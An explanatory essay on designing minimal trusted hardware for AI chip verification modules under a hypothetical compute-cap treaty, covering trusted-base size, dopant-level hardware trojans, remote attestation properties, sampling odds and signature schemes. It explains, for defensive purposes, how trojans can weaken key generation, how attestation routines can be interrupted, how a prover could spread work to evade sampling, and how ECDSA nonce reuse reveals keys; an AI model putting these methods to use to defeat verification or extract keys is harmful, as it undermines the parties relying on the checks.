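# Which functions belong inside the trusted hardware of an AI chip verification module

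## What a verification module does and why its size matters

A verification module is a small electronic device, built into an AI chip or mounted beside it, that lets one state check whether another is keeping to an agreement about AI. The state or company that runs the chips and claims to comply is called the prover, and the state or body that checks the claim is called the verifier. No treaty yet specifies such a device, but researchers have published designs. Physicists working on nuclear disarmament have spent about thirty years on a similar device, the information barrier, which measures a secret warhead and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

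A verification module could prove its own identity, keep logs, tell the time, count computation, check its location or even classify the work running on the chip. Each function adds circuitry and software that somebody must trust without proof, so whoever specifies the module has to decide how much it should do.

Suppose two states agree to cap the compute used to train any AI model at $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations (an invented figure). At a steady $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, a run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for about 116 days. Every AI chip in the prover's data centres carries a module that counts operations and sends the verifier a total each month. The verifier adds up the totals and compares them with the prover's declared training runs.

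A real agreement would probably need more than this. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects such totals to give too little information to catch covert AI development. The cap requires only one number from each module, but even that number is hard to trust.

### Two ways to fail

The module can harm the verifier by reporting falsely, or the prover by leaking information. If it reports 40 when the chip did 100, the verifier may have restrained its own AI programme because of a false number. The module also sits next to a chip that handles model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customers' queries, and it has a communication link to a foreign government. If it sends anything besides the agreed total over that link, the prover is harmed.

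Arms control has separate terms, authentication and certification, for ruling out each failure. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes authentication as the inspector's assurance that the result reflects a true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to flip. Certification is the host's assurance that no side channel, meaning an unintended path such as timing or radio emission, leaks secrets, whether by design or during a malfunction. These aims conflict. An inspector may want to open the device after the measurement, but the host has good reason to refuse because the device has just measured a warhead. Kütt and Glaser found that no system had ever satisfied both parties at once.

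For the same reason, neither side can simply supply the module. A prover could build in a counter that pauses on a secret signal, and a verifier could design the module to hide data in an innocent-looking output. Cankaya's example is a timestamp, which nobody can check and whose last digits look like noise. A neutral supplier's module could also be compromised. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that most chip design companies now rely on offshore foundries, and it lists hardware trojans (malicious changes hidden in a chip during design or manufacture) among the risks. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors could resist pressure from foreign governments or their own.

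He concludes that a chip that processes information stays untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Some designs therefore avoid using any chip that both sides must trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more open to a shared device. They suggest that all parties agree on one open design, as simple as possible and perhaps jointly developed, and that provers oversee the manufacture of the devices and scan them once finished. They concede this would be challenging.

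### The trusted base

A module's trusted base is all the circuitry, firmware and keys whose failure or sabotage could, without anyone noticing, make a false report pass or leak secrets. These parts are called trusted because the module depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy. A part belongs in the trusted base if an adversary who built it could cause either of these failures undetected. Which parts can stay outside depends on three pieces of cryptography.

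A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different output, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A verifier that holds a log's hash can therefore tell later whether someone has altered the log, without having read it. A hash used this way is called a commitment. It binds the prover to the data without revealing them, provided the data are too varied to guess.

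A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The module keeps the private key and signs with it; the verifier holds the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. A nonce is a number used once, which the verifier sends as a challenge. In the example of the cap, the verifier sends a fresh nonce each month and the module returns its count together with

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(H(\text{module ID} \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{count})\big),$$

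where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the items stand end to end. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks $\sigma$ with the public key. A prover that resends January's low total in February fails the check, because the old signature covers the old nonce. A signed statement of this kind, about a device's identity or state, is an attestation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses the same tools in the other direction: the chip checks the signature on a licence that permits it to run, and a random nonce stops anyone from reusing an old licence.

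The disk on which the prover stores past reports can stay outside the trusted base, because editing a report invalidates its signature. The private key has to be inside, along with the circuit that signs and the random number generator that produced the key. The counter has to be inside too, because a signature proves only that the holder of a key signed a message. If the counter skips every second operation, the module signs the wrong number and every signature check still succeeds.

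A module can hash its firmware, the low-level software stored in the device, and sign the result so that the verifier can check whether the agreed version is running. But the firmware takes part in measuring itself, and Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware might hide its malicious properties. They suggest opening the chip and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run.

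### The case for a small trusted base

A smaller trusted base leaves less to inspect and fewer places to hide a change. Designers of information barriers mostly accepted this principle but didn't follow it. One American system ran on Windows XP Embedded, and Kütt and Glaser's first prototype ran Linux on a board with a proprietary processor. Their second prototype used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit, so an inspector can compare a chip against a known design. The 6502, running in an Apple IIe, was still powerful enough for the task. It sorted gamma-ray counts into twelve energy bins, compared them with a reference using a chi-squared test, and detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

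Half of the argument, however, rests on the hardware's age. Nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that did not yet exist. That reasoning does not apply to a newly designed module, so its small size is the only remaining reason to trust it.

A smaller module makes hardware trojans easier to detect. One common test compares the power draw of a suspect chip with that of a chip known to be clean. According to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), such tests typically miss a trojan more than three or four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip around it. A trojan of about a million transistors could therefore escape notice in a processor with ten billion, but to escape notice in a module with 100,000, it would have to be limited to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

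The same holds for code. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that, even after decades of scrutiny, people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Keeping programs small also makes it more feasible to formally verify them, which means proving mathematically that code or circuitry meets its specification. Formal verification takes a great deal of labour and becomes much harder as complexity grows.

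Small, dedicated components can still be broken. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. Such a module only guards keys and runs cryptography. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of a similar component, which held a high security certification.

### Trojans that add nothing

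Trojans that take up no extra room are a more awkward objection. Manufacturers make transistors by implanting foreign atoms, called dopants, which give a region of silicon either a surplus or a shortage of electrons. Becker and colleagues swapped the dopant type in a few places. In an inverter, a gate that outputs the opposite of its input, their change permanently connects the output to the supply voltage and cuts its path to ground, so the gate outputs 1 whatever its input. The trojan adds no transistors or wires, and photographs of the wiring layers match the original design exactly.

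They tried the method on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The last stage of that generator computes

$$r = \mathrm{AES}_K(c),$$

where AES is a standard cipher and $K$ and $c$ are two 128-bit registers that the chip refreshes from physical noise. The trojan fixes most of the register bits at values the attacker knows and leaves $n$ bits unknown. With $n = 32$, the attacker has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities in place of $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The cipher scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output still looks random, and the altered generator passed both its built-in self-test and a standard statistical test suite. If a verification module drew its private key from such a generator, whoever planted the trojan could work out the key and sign any count they liked. No designer can remove this weakness by trimming the module, since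 something has to generate the key.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, built a test chip on the same principle as these trojans and could see the dopant types with a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam. They relied on passive voltage contrast, an effect already familiar to engineers who diagnose faulty chips. Cankaya therefore overstates the difficulty in calling the trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. The experiment did not show how many transistors a laboratory can check, and Becker and colleagues thought the job impractical for a large design with millions of them. A module with tens of thousands is a much more reasonable target, so this attack partly supports the argument for a minimal module, which it had seemed to defeat.

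However, opening a chip and photographing its layers destroys it, so a laboratory cannot use this method to clear the modules that go into service. Tests that leave the chip intact are weak. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) rates ordinary functional testing as negligible assurance against a skilled modification that preserves normal behaviour. It proposes measuring every device's power draw and sending those with unusual readings to a laboratory. That helps, but power measurements tend to miss very small trojans. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey of threats and countermeasures from chip design through to manufacturing, concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. It recommends layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose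 compromise would do most damage, which would surely include a treaty's verification module.

### Sampling and copies

A small module is easier to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then check a few randomly selected chips to confirm that the factory built them as designed. If a fraction $f$ of all modules carries a trojan, a random sample of $k$ modules contains at least one compromised module with probability about $1-(1-f)^k$.

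The compute cap and that formula together give the number of modules to examine. If the prover runs two million AI chips, roughly the upper estimate that Baker and colleagues cite for Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024, it must falsify 5 percent of the modules to hide a forbidden run on 100,000 chips. A sample of 59 then has a 95 percent chance of including at least one falsified module. The prover could instead spread the run over 20,000 chips and 19 months, which would lower the share to 1 percent and raise the required sample to 299. If the laboratory recognises an altered chip only half the time, both sample sizes roughly double. These are small quantities of hardware, and the cost of each examination depends heavily on how much circuitry there is to scan. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security component, and speeding up the work by stripping separate copies of the chip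 down to different layers.

These odds of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography in which the adversary wants above all to stay hidden. For such an adversary, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

The calculation covers only whether the chips match their design, so the parties have to vet the design separately for backdoors. It also gives the verifier much more assurance than the prover, because cheating on a compute cap takes thousands of false modules, while a single leaking module next to the right chip might be enough to reveal something valuable. The prover has to rely on other measures, above all physical control over what the modules can transmit.

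Independent copies partly close that second gap. Cankaya wants monitoring devices to be as minimal as possible so that the parties can install several, from different supply chains, and cross-check their outputs. For the compute cap, each side would build its own counter for the same chip, and a total would leave the building only if both counters agreed. The prover would have to corrupt the verifier's counter to report a false total, and any data the verifier hid in the total would make it differ from the prover's count. Neither side would have to prove to the other that its hardware is uncompromised. Duplicating a simple counter costs little, much less than duplicating a processor that classifies workloads.

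However, a disagreement between the copies can itself carry information. It could come from a stray cosmic ray or an attempt to cheat, and a malicious counter can also give a wrong answer on purpose, which Cankaya estimates leaks one bit each time. A module that reports once a month could leak at most twelve bits a year this way, too few for almost any secret, but two million modules could in principle leak 24 million. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on how many mismatches to attribute to chance.

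## Measuring the trusted base against existing security chips

If two states want a small verification module, they need a way to measure its trusted base, and both must be able to repeat the measurement. Makers of security chips publish figures that look comparable but cover different parts of the chip. Some give the size of the logic and leave out the memory, while others give the size of the memory and keep the logic secret.

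The parties first draw a boundary around every part that belongs in the trusted base. They then fill in six entries for everything inside it:

1. Logic gates, in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate, a basic circuit of about four transistors. Chip designers usually count in thousands (kGE).
2. Memory bits, listed by type of memory.
3. Firmware, in lines of source code and in bytes once compiled.
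4. Secret keys, with a note of who created each one and who could hold a copy.
5. External interfaces, meaning every connection through which data can enter or leave, including those for debugging.
6. Design tools, meaning the programs that turn source code into firmware or circuitry, and those that check the result.

The boundary of the trusted base is easy to draw too tightly. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust (the part of a chip on which its other security functions depend) that companies build into data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* puts the memory for Caliptra's processor and the physical noise source that can feed its random number generator outside the block, so counting only the gates inside the block would miss both.

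### Gates and memory

Suppose the module for the compute cap runs 64 KB of firmware from SRAM, the fast memory that designers place beside a processor. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, so the memory takes

$$64 \times 1024 \times 8 \times 6 = 3{,}145{,}728 \text{ transistors}.$$

By comparison, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allows 40,000 transistors for a security block built around a compact signature circuit. According to its *Datasheet*, SERV, a processor designed to be the smallest that can run the open RISC-V instruction set, occupies 2,100 gate equivalents, or about 8,400 transistors. Even if the module contained both, memory would make up more than 98 percent of the total.

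One research prototype has similar proportions. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (2022) estimates that its design adds 166.4 million transistors to a machine, of which 162 million are on-chip memory. It compares this with the 15 billion transistors in a phone processor and estimates the extra hardware cost at one or two percent. That comparison is a fair way to judge manufacturing cost, but an inspector still has to examine 166 million transistors, regardless of the size of the processor beside them.

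Gate equivalents understate the imbalance, because they measure area and memory cells pack more tightly than logic. OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip, has 128 KB of working SRAM, according to *TitanCFI* (2024). At six transistors per bit, that is 6.3 million. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024), an automated report on the size of each part of the chip, lists the main SRAM at 724 kGE, which would suggest only 2.9 million at four transistors per gate. At that density, the 64 KB in the example would contain about 80 times as many transistors as the signature circuit but take up only about 40 times its area.

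Neither ratio measures how hard the memory is to trust. An SRAM array repeats one cell hundreds of thousands of times, so an inspector can compare each cell with its neighbours, but the program stored in the array has no such pattern. A 64 KB memory holds 16,384 standard-length RISC-V instructions, and changing a few of them could falsify the count without altering any transistors. SRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off, so the parties have to include the permanent memory that holds the firmware in the total. They should also include error-checking bits, which add 22 percent to Caliptra's instruction memory (seven bits for every 32 bits of program).

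### How counting rules change the figures

Even a transistor count depends on what is included. Kütt and Glaser give 4,237 transistors for the 6502, the processor in their warhead-inspection prototype, including 1,019 that act only as resistors. The blog post *intel x86 documentation has more pages* (2013) lists other counts. A team that traced every transistor on photographs of the chip counted 3,510 without the resistor-like ones, and including them gives 4,528. Manufacturers often also count empty positions in a chip's fixed tables, where a transistor could have gone, which raises the total to 6,630. Some popular histories give 9,000, a figure the post's writer could not explain.

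A chip's size can change quickly while its design is still under development. OpenTitan measured its Earl Grey chip at 4,057 kGE on 25 February 2024, 4,346 kGE nine days later, and 4,407 kGE by 7 March. The 350 kGE added in those eleven days would hold almost forty compact signature circuits. A treaty that limited a module's gate count would therefore have to name the exact revision of the design, as well as the tool and settings used to count the gates.

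Leaving out a component causes larger errors. In the report of 5 March, the flash controller takes up 2.5 percent of Earl Grey, apparently because the figure excludes the flash memory itself. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a 22-nanometre layout of OpenTitan with 64 KB of emulated flash, in which the flash controller takes up about 35 percent of the area. The public-key cryptography accelerator has a similar share in both, 9 percent and 11 percent, so most of the discrepancy probably comes from the memory.

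### VRASED, a nearly complete count

Among small designs, VRASED comes closest to a full set of entries. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) introduced it as a way for a simple device to prove what is in its memory. A short program in read-only memory (ROM) combines a secret key with the memory's contents to produce a 256-bit code, and a verifier with the same key checks that code. A hardware monitor resets the processor if other software tries to read the key or interrupt the program. VRASED's designers formally verified the monitor and took the cryptography from a library that others had already verified.

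VRASED's designers built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry can be configured after manufacture, so they measured its logic in lookup tables (small configurable pieces of logic) and registers (which store one bit each). The processor and monitor together use 1,964 lookup tables and 721 registers. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* assumes 36 transistors for a lookup table and 24 for a register, which would make VRASED's logic about 88,000 transistors. The same factors give SERV about 8,400 transistors on the same family of FPGA, in line with its gate count. SERV's figures on two other makers' FPGAs are 11,000 and 12,500, so the conversion could easily be wrong by half.

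VRASED also reserves 2,332 bytes of RAM for the attestation program's working data, which no other software can read. That comes to about 112,000 transistors, more than all the logic. VRASED describes ways to avoid reserving this RAM. The program can repeat its calculation with a dummy key, which overwrites any traces of the real one, but the time to attest 4 KB then rises from 0.45 to 0.9 seconds, and the device has to erase its whole RAM whenever it starts. Alternatively, the compiler can insert clean-up instructions, but then the parties have to trust more of the compiler.

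The choice between firmware and fixed-function logic, meaning circuitry that does one task and runs no software, involves a similar trade-off. SANCUS, an earlier design, does its attestation entirely in hardware. The VRASED paper reports that SANCUS needs 12 times as many extra lookup tables as VRASED and 22 times as many extra registers, and attributes the difference to relying on hardware alone. By the conversion above, SANCUS adds about 72,000 transistors of logic and VRASED only about 5,300. But VRASED's reserved RAM brings its total to roughly 117,000 even before its ROM, so on these rough figures it is the larger design once memory is counted. There is still more reason to trust VRASED, because its designers proved its properties, while SANCUS came with no proof.

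Two extensions to VRASED show that the number of gates is a poor guide to the effort of verification. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) adds a record of the latest change to the attested memory, so that malware cannot run between two checks and erase itself unnoticed. One version needs only 13 lookup tables and four registers, or fewer than 600 transistors, and 127 lines of hardware code. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) adds VERSA, which protects sensor data from malicious software on the device that collects them. VERSA increases the number of lookup tables by 12 percent, from 1,891 to 2,109, but the time a computer needs to check the proofs rises about 35,000-fold, from 0.4 seconds to nearly four hours.

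### Keys, interfaces and tools

A 256-bit key fits in about 1,500 transistors of SRAM, but a copy of it may be all an attacker needs to forge reports. The company that builds Caliptra into a chip normally chooses a key that helps conceal the device's other secrets, and CHIPS Alliance tells it to protect knowledge of that key. The company's staff and computers are therefore part of the trusted base. STMicroelectronics sells a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that guards keys in computers, with two signing keys already installed, so a treaty party would need to be convinced that nobody had kept copies. Any verifier that holds VRASED's key to check reports can also use it to forge them.

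Interfaces matter most to the prover. Earl Grey's USB port occupies only 14 kGE, 0.3 percent of the chip, but it could leak any secret that reached the module. The chip also has four serial ports of one kind, three of another, and various other connections. With the USB port, these take up about 450 kGE, a tenth of the chip. Caliptra has 64 general-purpose output wires that its firmware can switch on and off. A module for the compute cap would need little more than a connection to the AI chip and a single link to the outside.

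Design tools can alter a module without changing its source code. Caliptra contains duplicate logic to resist attackers who disturb the chip's operation or study its power draw. CHIPS Alliance warns that synthesis, the automatic conversion of hardware code into gates, can delete this logic as redundant unless engineers mark it for protection. Another program can then check that the gates still match the code. For Caliptra 1.0, CHIPS Alliance compared 156,211 points and found no mismatch, but it had not yet run that check when it published the figures for version 2.0.3. Someone also has to read the tools' reports, and OpenTitan's run of 5 March produced 143,579 warnings under one heading alone.

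### Reference figures

The count has large gaps for commercial chips. The table below includes Infineon's TPM and its smart-card chip for bank cards, which is described in *SLE 78CFX3000P*. *SYNFI* (2022) explains that earlier root-of-trust chips were closed designs, so buyers had to trust the manufacturer. OpenTitan was meant to remove that need, though an open design also gives attackers more to study.

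| Design and source | What the figures include | Logic | Memory | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502, Kütt and Glaser | Processor only | 4,237 transistors, or about 1.1 kGE | External, not counted | None included |
| SERV, SERV | Processor core, apparently without storage for its registers | 2.1 kGE | External, not counted | None included |
| VRASED, *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* | Processor, monitor and attestation program, without the device's ordinary memory | 1,964 lookup tables and 721 registers, or about 88,000 transistors | 4,500 bytes of ROM and 2,332 bytes of reserved RAM | 4,621 lines of hardware code; the program fits in the ROM |
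| ST33KTPM, STMicroelectronics | Complete TPM | Undisclosed | 192 KB of permanent memory for keys and data | Undisclosed |
| SLE 78CFX3000P, Infineon | Complete smart-card chip | Undisclosed | 300 KB of flash and 8 KB of RAM | Undisclosed |
| Caliptra 1.0, CHIPS Alliance | Block with RAM and ROM | 97,151 µm², including 45,601 registers | 239,937 µm², including 128 KB for instructions and 128 KB for data | Not stated |
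| Caliptra 2.0.3, CHIPS Alliance | Block with RAM but without ROM | 172,012 µm² | 319,147 µm² | Not stated |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, 5 March 2024, OpenTitan | Complete chip, apparently without the flash itself | 2,479 kGE, plus 550 kGE for the connections at its edge | 1,317 kGE, including the main SRAM | Not stated |

Caliptra's areas cannot be converted into gate counts because CHIPS Alliance does not name the manufacturing process. The 46 percent rise in total area between the two versions is also a poor guide to how much Caliptra has grown, because the later measurement used a more advanced process, which normally fits more circuitry into the same space. Memory is easier to compare. By version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance had doubled the instruction and data memories to 256 KB each, which together take about 25 million transistors.

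At four transistors per gate equivalent, Earl Grey is equivalent in size to about 17 million transistors of logic. Power tests could miss a trojan a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of that size, or 1,700 to 17,000 transistors. SERV's whole processor core falls within that range. VRASED is therefore a much better starting point for a treaty module, although it lacks public-key signatures and its designers assumed that the device's own hardware was trustworthy.

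### What may leave the trusted base

A function can be moved out of the trusted base if the functions that remain inside, or the party relying on the result, would catch a false result from it. Under the compute cap, storing signed reports passes this test, and so does adding up the monthly totals, since the verifier can do the sum itself. Counting the chip's operations fails because nobody downstream has a second count to compare it with.

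Catching false results isn't always enough. The verifier would notice a wrong signature at once, but the signing circuit still has to stay inside the module because it could leak the private key. Equipment outside the module can also withhold a result, so the agreement has to treat a missing report as a possible violation, with some allowance for ordinary breakdowns.

Functions moved out of the module can go to the prover's untrusted equipment, the verifier's own equipment or human inspectors. The prover's equipment suits storage, networking and other work whose results the verifier can check with little effort. Moving work there gives the prover no secrets it did not already have. A module with one serial port, which takes about 22 kGE in Earl Grey, could leave all other communication to an ordinary computer in the prover's data centre. That computer could delay or discard reports but could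 not alter them undetected.

The verifier can run software of any size on its own equipment without asking the prover to trust it, but that software can use only the data the prover allows out. A monthly total reveals little about the prover's work. If the verifier wanted to look for suspicious patterns itself, it might ask for a count every second, or about 2.6 million numbers a month from each chip. These counts would show when the prover trained its models and for how long. The prover should keep the same signed data so it can repeat the verifier's calculation and contest a false accusation.

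Human inspectors can establish physical facts that a module's reports cannot prove, such as whether the module is attached to the right chip or whether the next building contains chips with no module. But inspectors are slow, and the prover may object to letting them in. The forbidden run in the example lasts 116 days, so it could begin and end between two annual visits. Inspection can replace a function inside the module only if cheating leaves a trace that lasts until the next visit, such as a broken seal, or if inspectors come often enough to catch the cheating in progress.

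## The cryptographic core that cannot be removed

Once a month the verifier of the compute cap receives a number from a data centre in another country and must decide whether a module produced it. The prover controls the building, the network and the computer that forwards the number. If the module held no secret, the prover could calculate anything the module calculates and send it in the module's place. El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012), in *SMART*, rejected a plain hash of a device's memory for this reason. Anyone, including malware that has taken over the device, can hash the expected contents.

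Some researchers have tried to replace the secret key with timing. The verifier asks for a checksum that the genuine device has barely enough time to compute, so a device that runs extra code to fake the answer replies late. According to *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, which introduced VRASED, this doesn't work where network delays vary or where a more powerful computer helps the device to cheat. A prover with 100,000 AI chips has many computers more powerful than the module. The module therefore needs a secret key to report its count remotely, though an inspector could read the count in person without one.

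### Five properties and the attacks they stop

Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation*, worked out what has to surround the key. They describe attestation as a function

$$\alpha = \mathrm{Attest}(K, s), \qquad s = (\text{challenge}, \text{state of the device}),$$

where $K$ is the key and $\alpha$ is the token that the device returns. A cheating prover can try to compute a valid token without the attestation routine, or it can try to make the genuine routine return a token for a state the device isn't really in. Blocking both takes five properties, and removing any one of them lets an attack through:

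1. Only the attestation routine can read the key. If other software can read it, the prover copies it and authenticates any report it likes.
2. The routine leaves behind nothing derived from the key except the token. HMAC, a common way to authenticate data with a hash function and a key, combines the key with a fixed public pattern before hashing. If that intermediate value stays in memory, one operation turns it back into the key.
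3. Nobody can change the routine. Otherwise the prover adds an instruction that copies the key into ordinary memory.
4. Nothing can interrupt the routine. Suppose malware sits in the second half of the memory. It waits until the routine has measured the first half, interrupts it, copies itself there and restores the second half to its proper contents. The routine then finishes and returns a correct token, with the malware still on the device.
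5. The routine starts only at its first instruction. If the prover can jump in just after the instruction that switches off interrupts, malware can move around during the measurement again. Jumping between fragments of the routine may even make it reveal the key.

The challenge also has to be new each time, but it need not be random. Francillon and colleagues allow a sequence number or a timestamp as well as a nonce. *Privacy-from-Birth* describes an optional version of VRASED in which the device stores the last challenge it accepted and requires the next one to be larger. In that version, the verifier must also authenticate its requests, which matters if a request can specify the region of memory to attest. A treaty module could rule that out by fixing in hardware what it attests.

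Fixed-function logic must satisfy the same five properties, as Francillon and colleagues point out, though some become easier to satisfy. A circuit that runs no software has no instructions to jump between, but bad timing can still corrupt its report. Suppose the module counts in units of a billion operations and copies the count to the signing circuit in two 32-bit halves, upper half first. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, the lower half returns to zero about every 72 minutes. If that happens between the two copies, the signed total omits about 72 minutes of work, so the circuit has to freeze the count before copying it.

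SMART guards its key with a few comparators. They check the program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction, against the address range of the routine in read-only memory. Software can access the key only while the program counter is inside that range, and an attempt to access it from anywhere else resets the chip. On the MSP430, a small 16-bit microcontroller, the changes to the processor core added 0.7 kGE. The read-only memory for the routine, which is 487 lines of C, took 12.7 kGE, about eighteen times as much.

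Even this small design contained a mistake. SMART's routine begins by disabling interrupts, and El Defrawy and colleagues assumed that this took effect immediately. While working on their proofs, VRASED's designers found that an interrupt could arrive before it took effect and expose the key. VRASED's hardware monitor prevents this because it doesn't rely on the instruction that disables interrupts. It also checks direct memory access, which lets other components read and write memory without using the processor. Otherwise, a component under the prover's control could read the key or move malware out of the region being measured during the measurement.

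All three papers exclude physical attacks. That is reasonable for a sensor that catches malware over the internet, but a treaty module spends years in a building the adversary owns. The five properties are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a treaty module.

### A block with no secret to steal

The off-switch proposed in James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* does not require the chip to guard a secret key. Petrie would scatter thousands of security blocks across an AI chip, each controlling a small function that the chip cannot work without. Each block issues its own 128-bit nonce and checks the licence that an authoriser returns against a public key wired into its circuitry. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance.

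Petrie allows about 9,000 gates for a circuit that checks signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used algorithm based on elliptic curves. The random number generator takes fewer than 100, and the rest of the logic is simple. At four transistors per gate, he estimates about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie's figure for ECDSA is too low. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor of 8,958 gate equivalents that performs point multiplication, the main step in ECDSA, on a 163-bit curve. Checking a signature also takes a hash, further arithmetic and a second point multiplication. In *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, Wenger and Hutter (2011) designed complete ECDSA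 circuits, including memory, for curves of 191 and 192 bits. The smaller of their signature-checking circuits takes 15,747 gate equivalents, or about 63,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks of that size would still occupy only 0.8 percent of an H100, so Petrie's conclusion about cost still holds, but an inspector would have to examine over 50 percent more circuitry in each block than his figure implies. A modern design would be larger still, because it would use a bigger curve and replace the circuits' hash function, SHA-1, which researchers have since broken. Designers now usually choose 256-bit curves because the best known attacks on an $n$-bit curve take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

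An attacker who photographs every transistor in one of Petrie's blocks, or records its power draw, learns only a public key. An attacker who replaced that key could sign their own licences, but wiring the key into the circuit makes that harder. A verification module can't copy this arrangement. Petrie's block only has to recognise the authoriser, who holds the secret, whereas a verification module has to prove its own identity to a verifier and so must hold a secret itself.

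### What holding a secret adds

The signing arithmetic needs little circuitry. Wenger and Hutter's smaller signing circuit takes 14,644 gate equivalents, slightly fewer than their checking circuit. Wenger (2013) cut the dedicated circuitry to about 4,000 gate equivalents by placing an accelerator between an existing processor and its memory. In a treaty module, that figure would understate the trusted hardware, because the processor and memory also handle the key and so become part of the trusted base.

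El Defrawy and colleagues suggest writing the key into the device at production, or letting an authorised party write it later without being able to read it back. Either way, somebody outside the device has had a copy. A module can avoid this by creating its own key, which takes little arithmetic, since an ECDSA public key needs just one point multiplication. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) takes this approach in a signer for spacecraft that uses ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Key generation, signing and checking run as three programs on one set of arithmetic circuits, and the key never appears on the connection to the main processor.

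The verifier then has to learn which public key belongs to which module. For radio tags, Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber (2010) rely on a central authority that signs a certificate for each tag's public key. Rival states may have no authority that both accept, so inspectors would have to be present when each module first outputs its public key. Otherwise the prover could register a key from an ordinary computer.

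The key also has to survive power cuts. VRASED keeps it in read-only memory, so the factory knows it. A module could instead write its own key once using antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage makes permanently conductive. A well-equipped laboratory might still extract the key, and the prover could then use an ordinary computer to answer challenges, even if the extraction had destroyed the module. Petrie recommends that any stored secrets differ from block to block. If every module under the compute cap has its own key, the prover must extract 100,000 keys to hide its 116-day run.

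An attacker can extract the key without opening the chip. Power draw and radio emissions vary with the data a chip is processing, and an attacker who records them over many signatures may be able to reconstruct the key. Petrie's countermeasures include algorithms that always take the same time and hardware that evens out the power draw. Masking, another defence, splits each secret value into random shares, so the circuit must process several values instead of one. An attacker can also disturb the chip with a voltage dip or a laser until it makes an error that helps reveal the key, and Petrie suggests detectors for such attacks. Wenger and Hutter optimised their 14,644-gate design for area, speed and power, so a protected signer would need more gates. A module that signs twelve reports a year gives an attacker few signatures to record, but only if it refuses extra challenges from the prover.

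### Choosing the algorithm

A message authentication code requires the least circuitry of the options. It uses one key both to produce and to check a short tag. *A Cryptographic Processor for Low-Resource Devices* describes a chip that combines ECDSA signing with AES, a cipher that can produce such tags. The chip has a total of 21,502 gate equivalents, including 2,387 for AES and 889 for SHA-1, though both reuse circuitry that the chip needs for ECDSA.

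Francillon and colleagues see only one potential advantage in using signatures instead of a shared key: outsiders can check them. But they assume the verifier is honest, and the parties to a treaty can't assume that. A verifier that holds the module's key can fabricate a report of a violation, and no third state could tell it from a genuine one. The prover's spies could steal keys from the verifier's computers, which would hold two million of them. Each additional state that wanted to check reports would need its own key in every module, because states that shared a key could forge reports to one another. Two states that never had to convince anyone else might accept these drawbacks, since a verifier gains little by forging reports that only it will read.

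ECDSA needs no shared key, but it does need a new secret number for every signature. For a private key $d$, a message hash $h$ and a secret number $k$, the signature is a pair $(r, s)$. The module obtains $r$ by multiplying a fixed point on the curve by $k$, and then computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd),$$

with all arithmetic modulo a public prime. If it uses the same $k$ for two different reports, anyone can subtract one equation from the other and solve for the private key:

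$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - h_1}{r}.$$

An attacker who can predict $k$ for a single report can compute the key with the formula for $d$, so the random number generator has to work every month.

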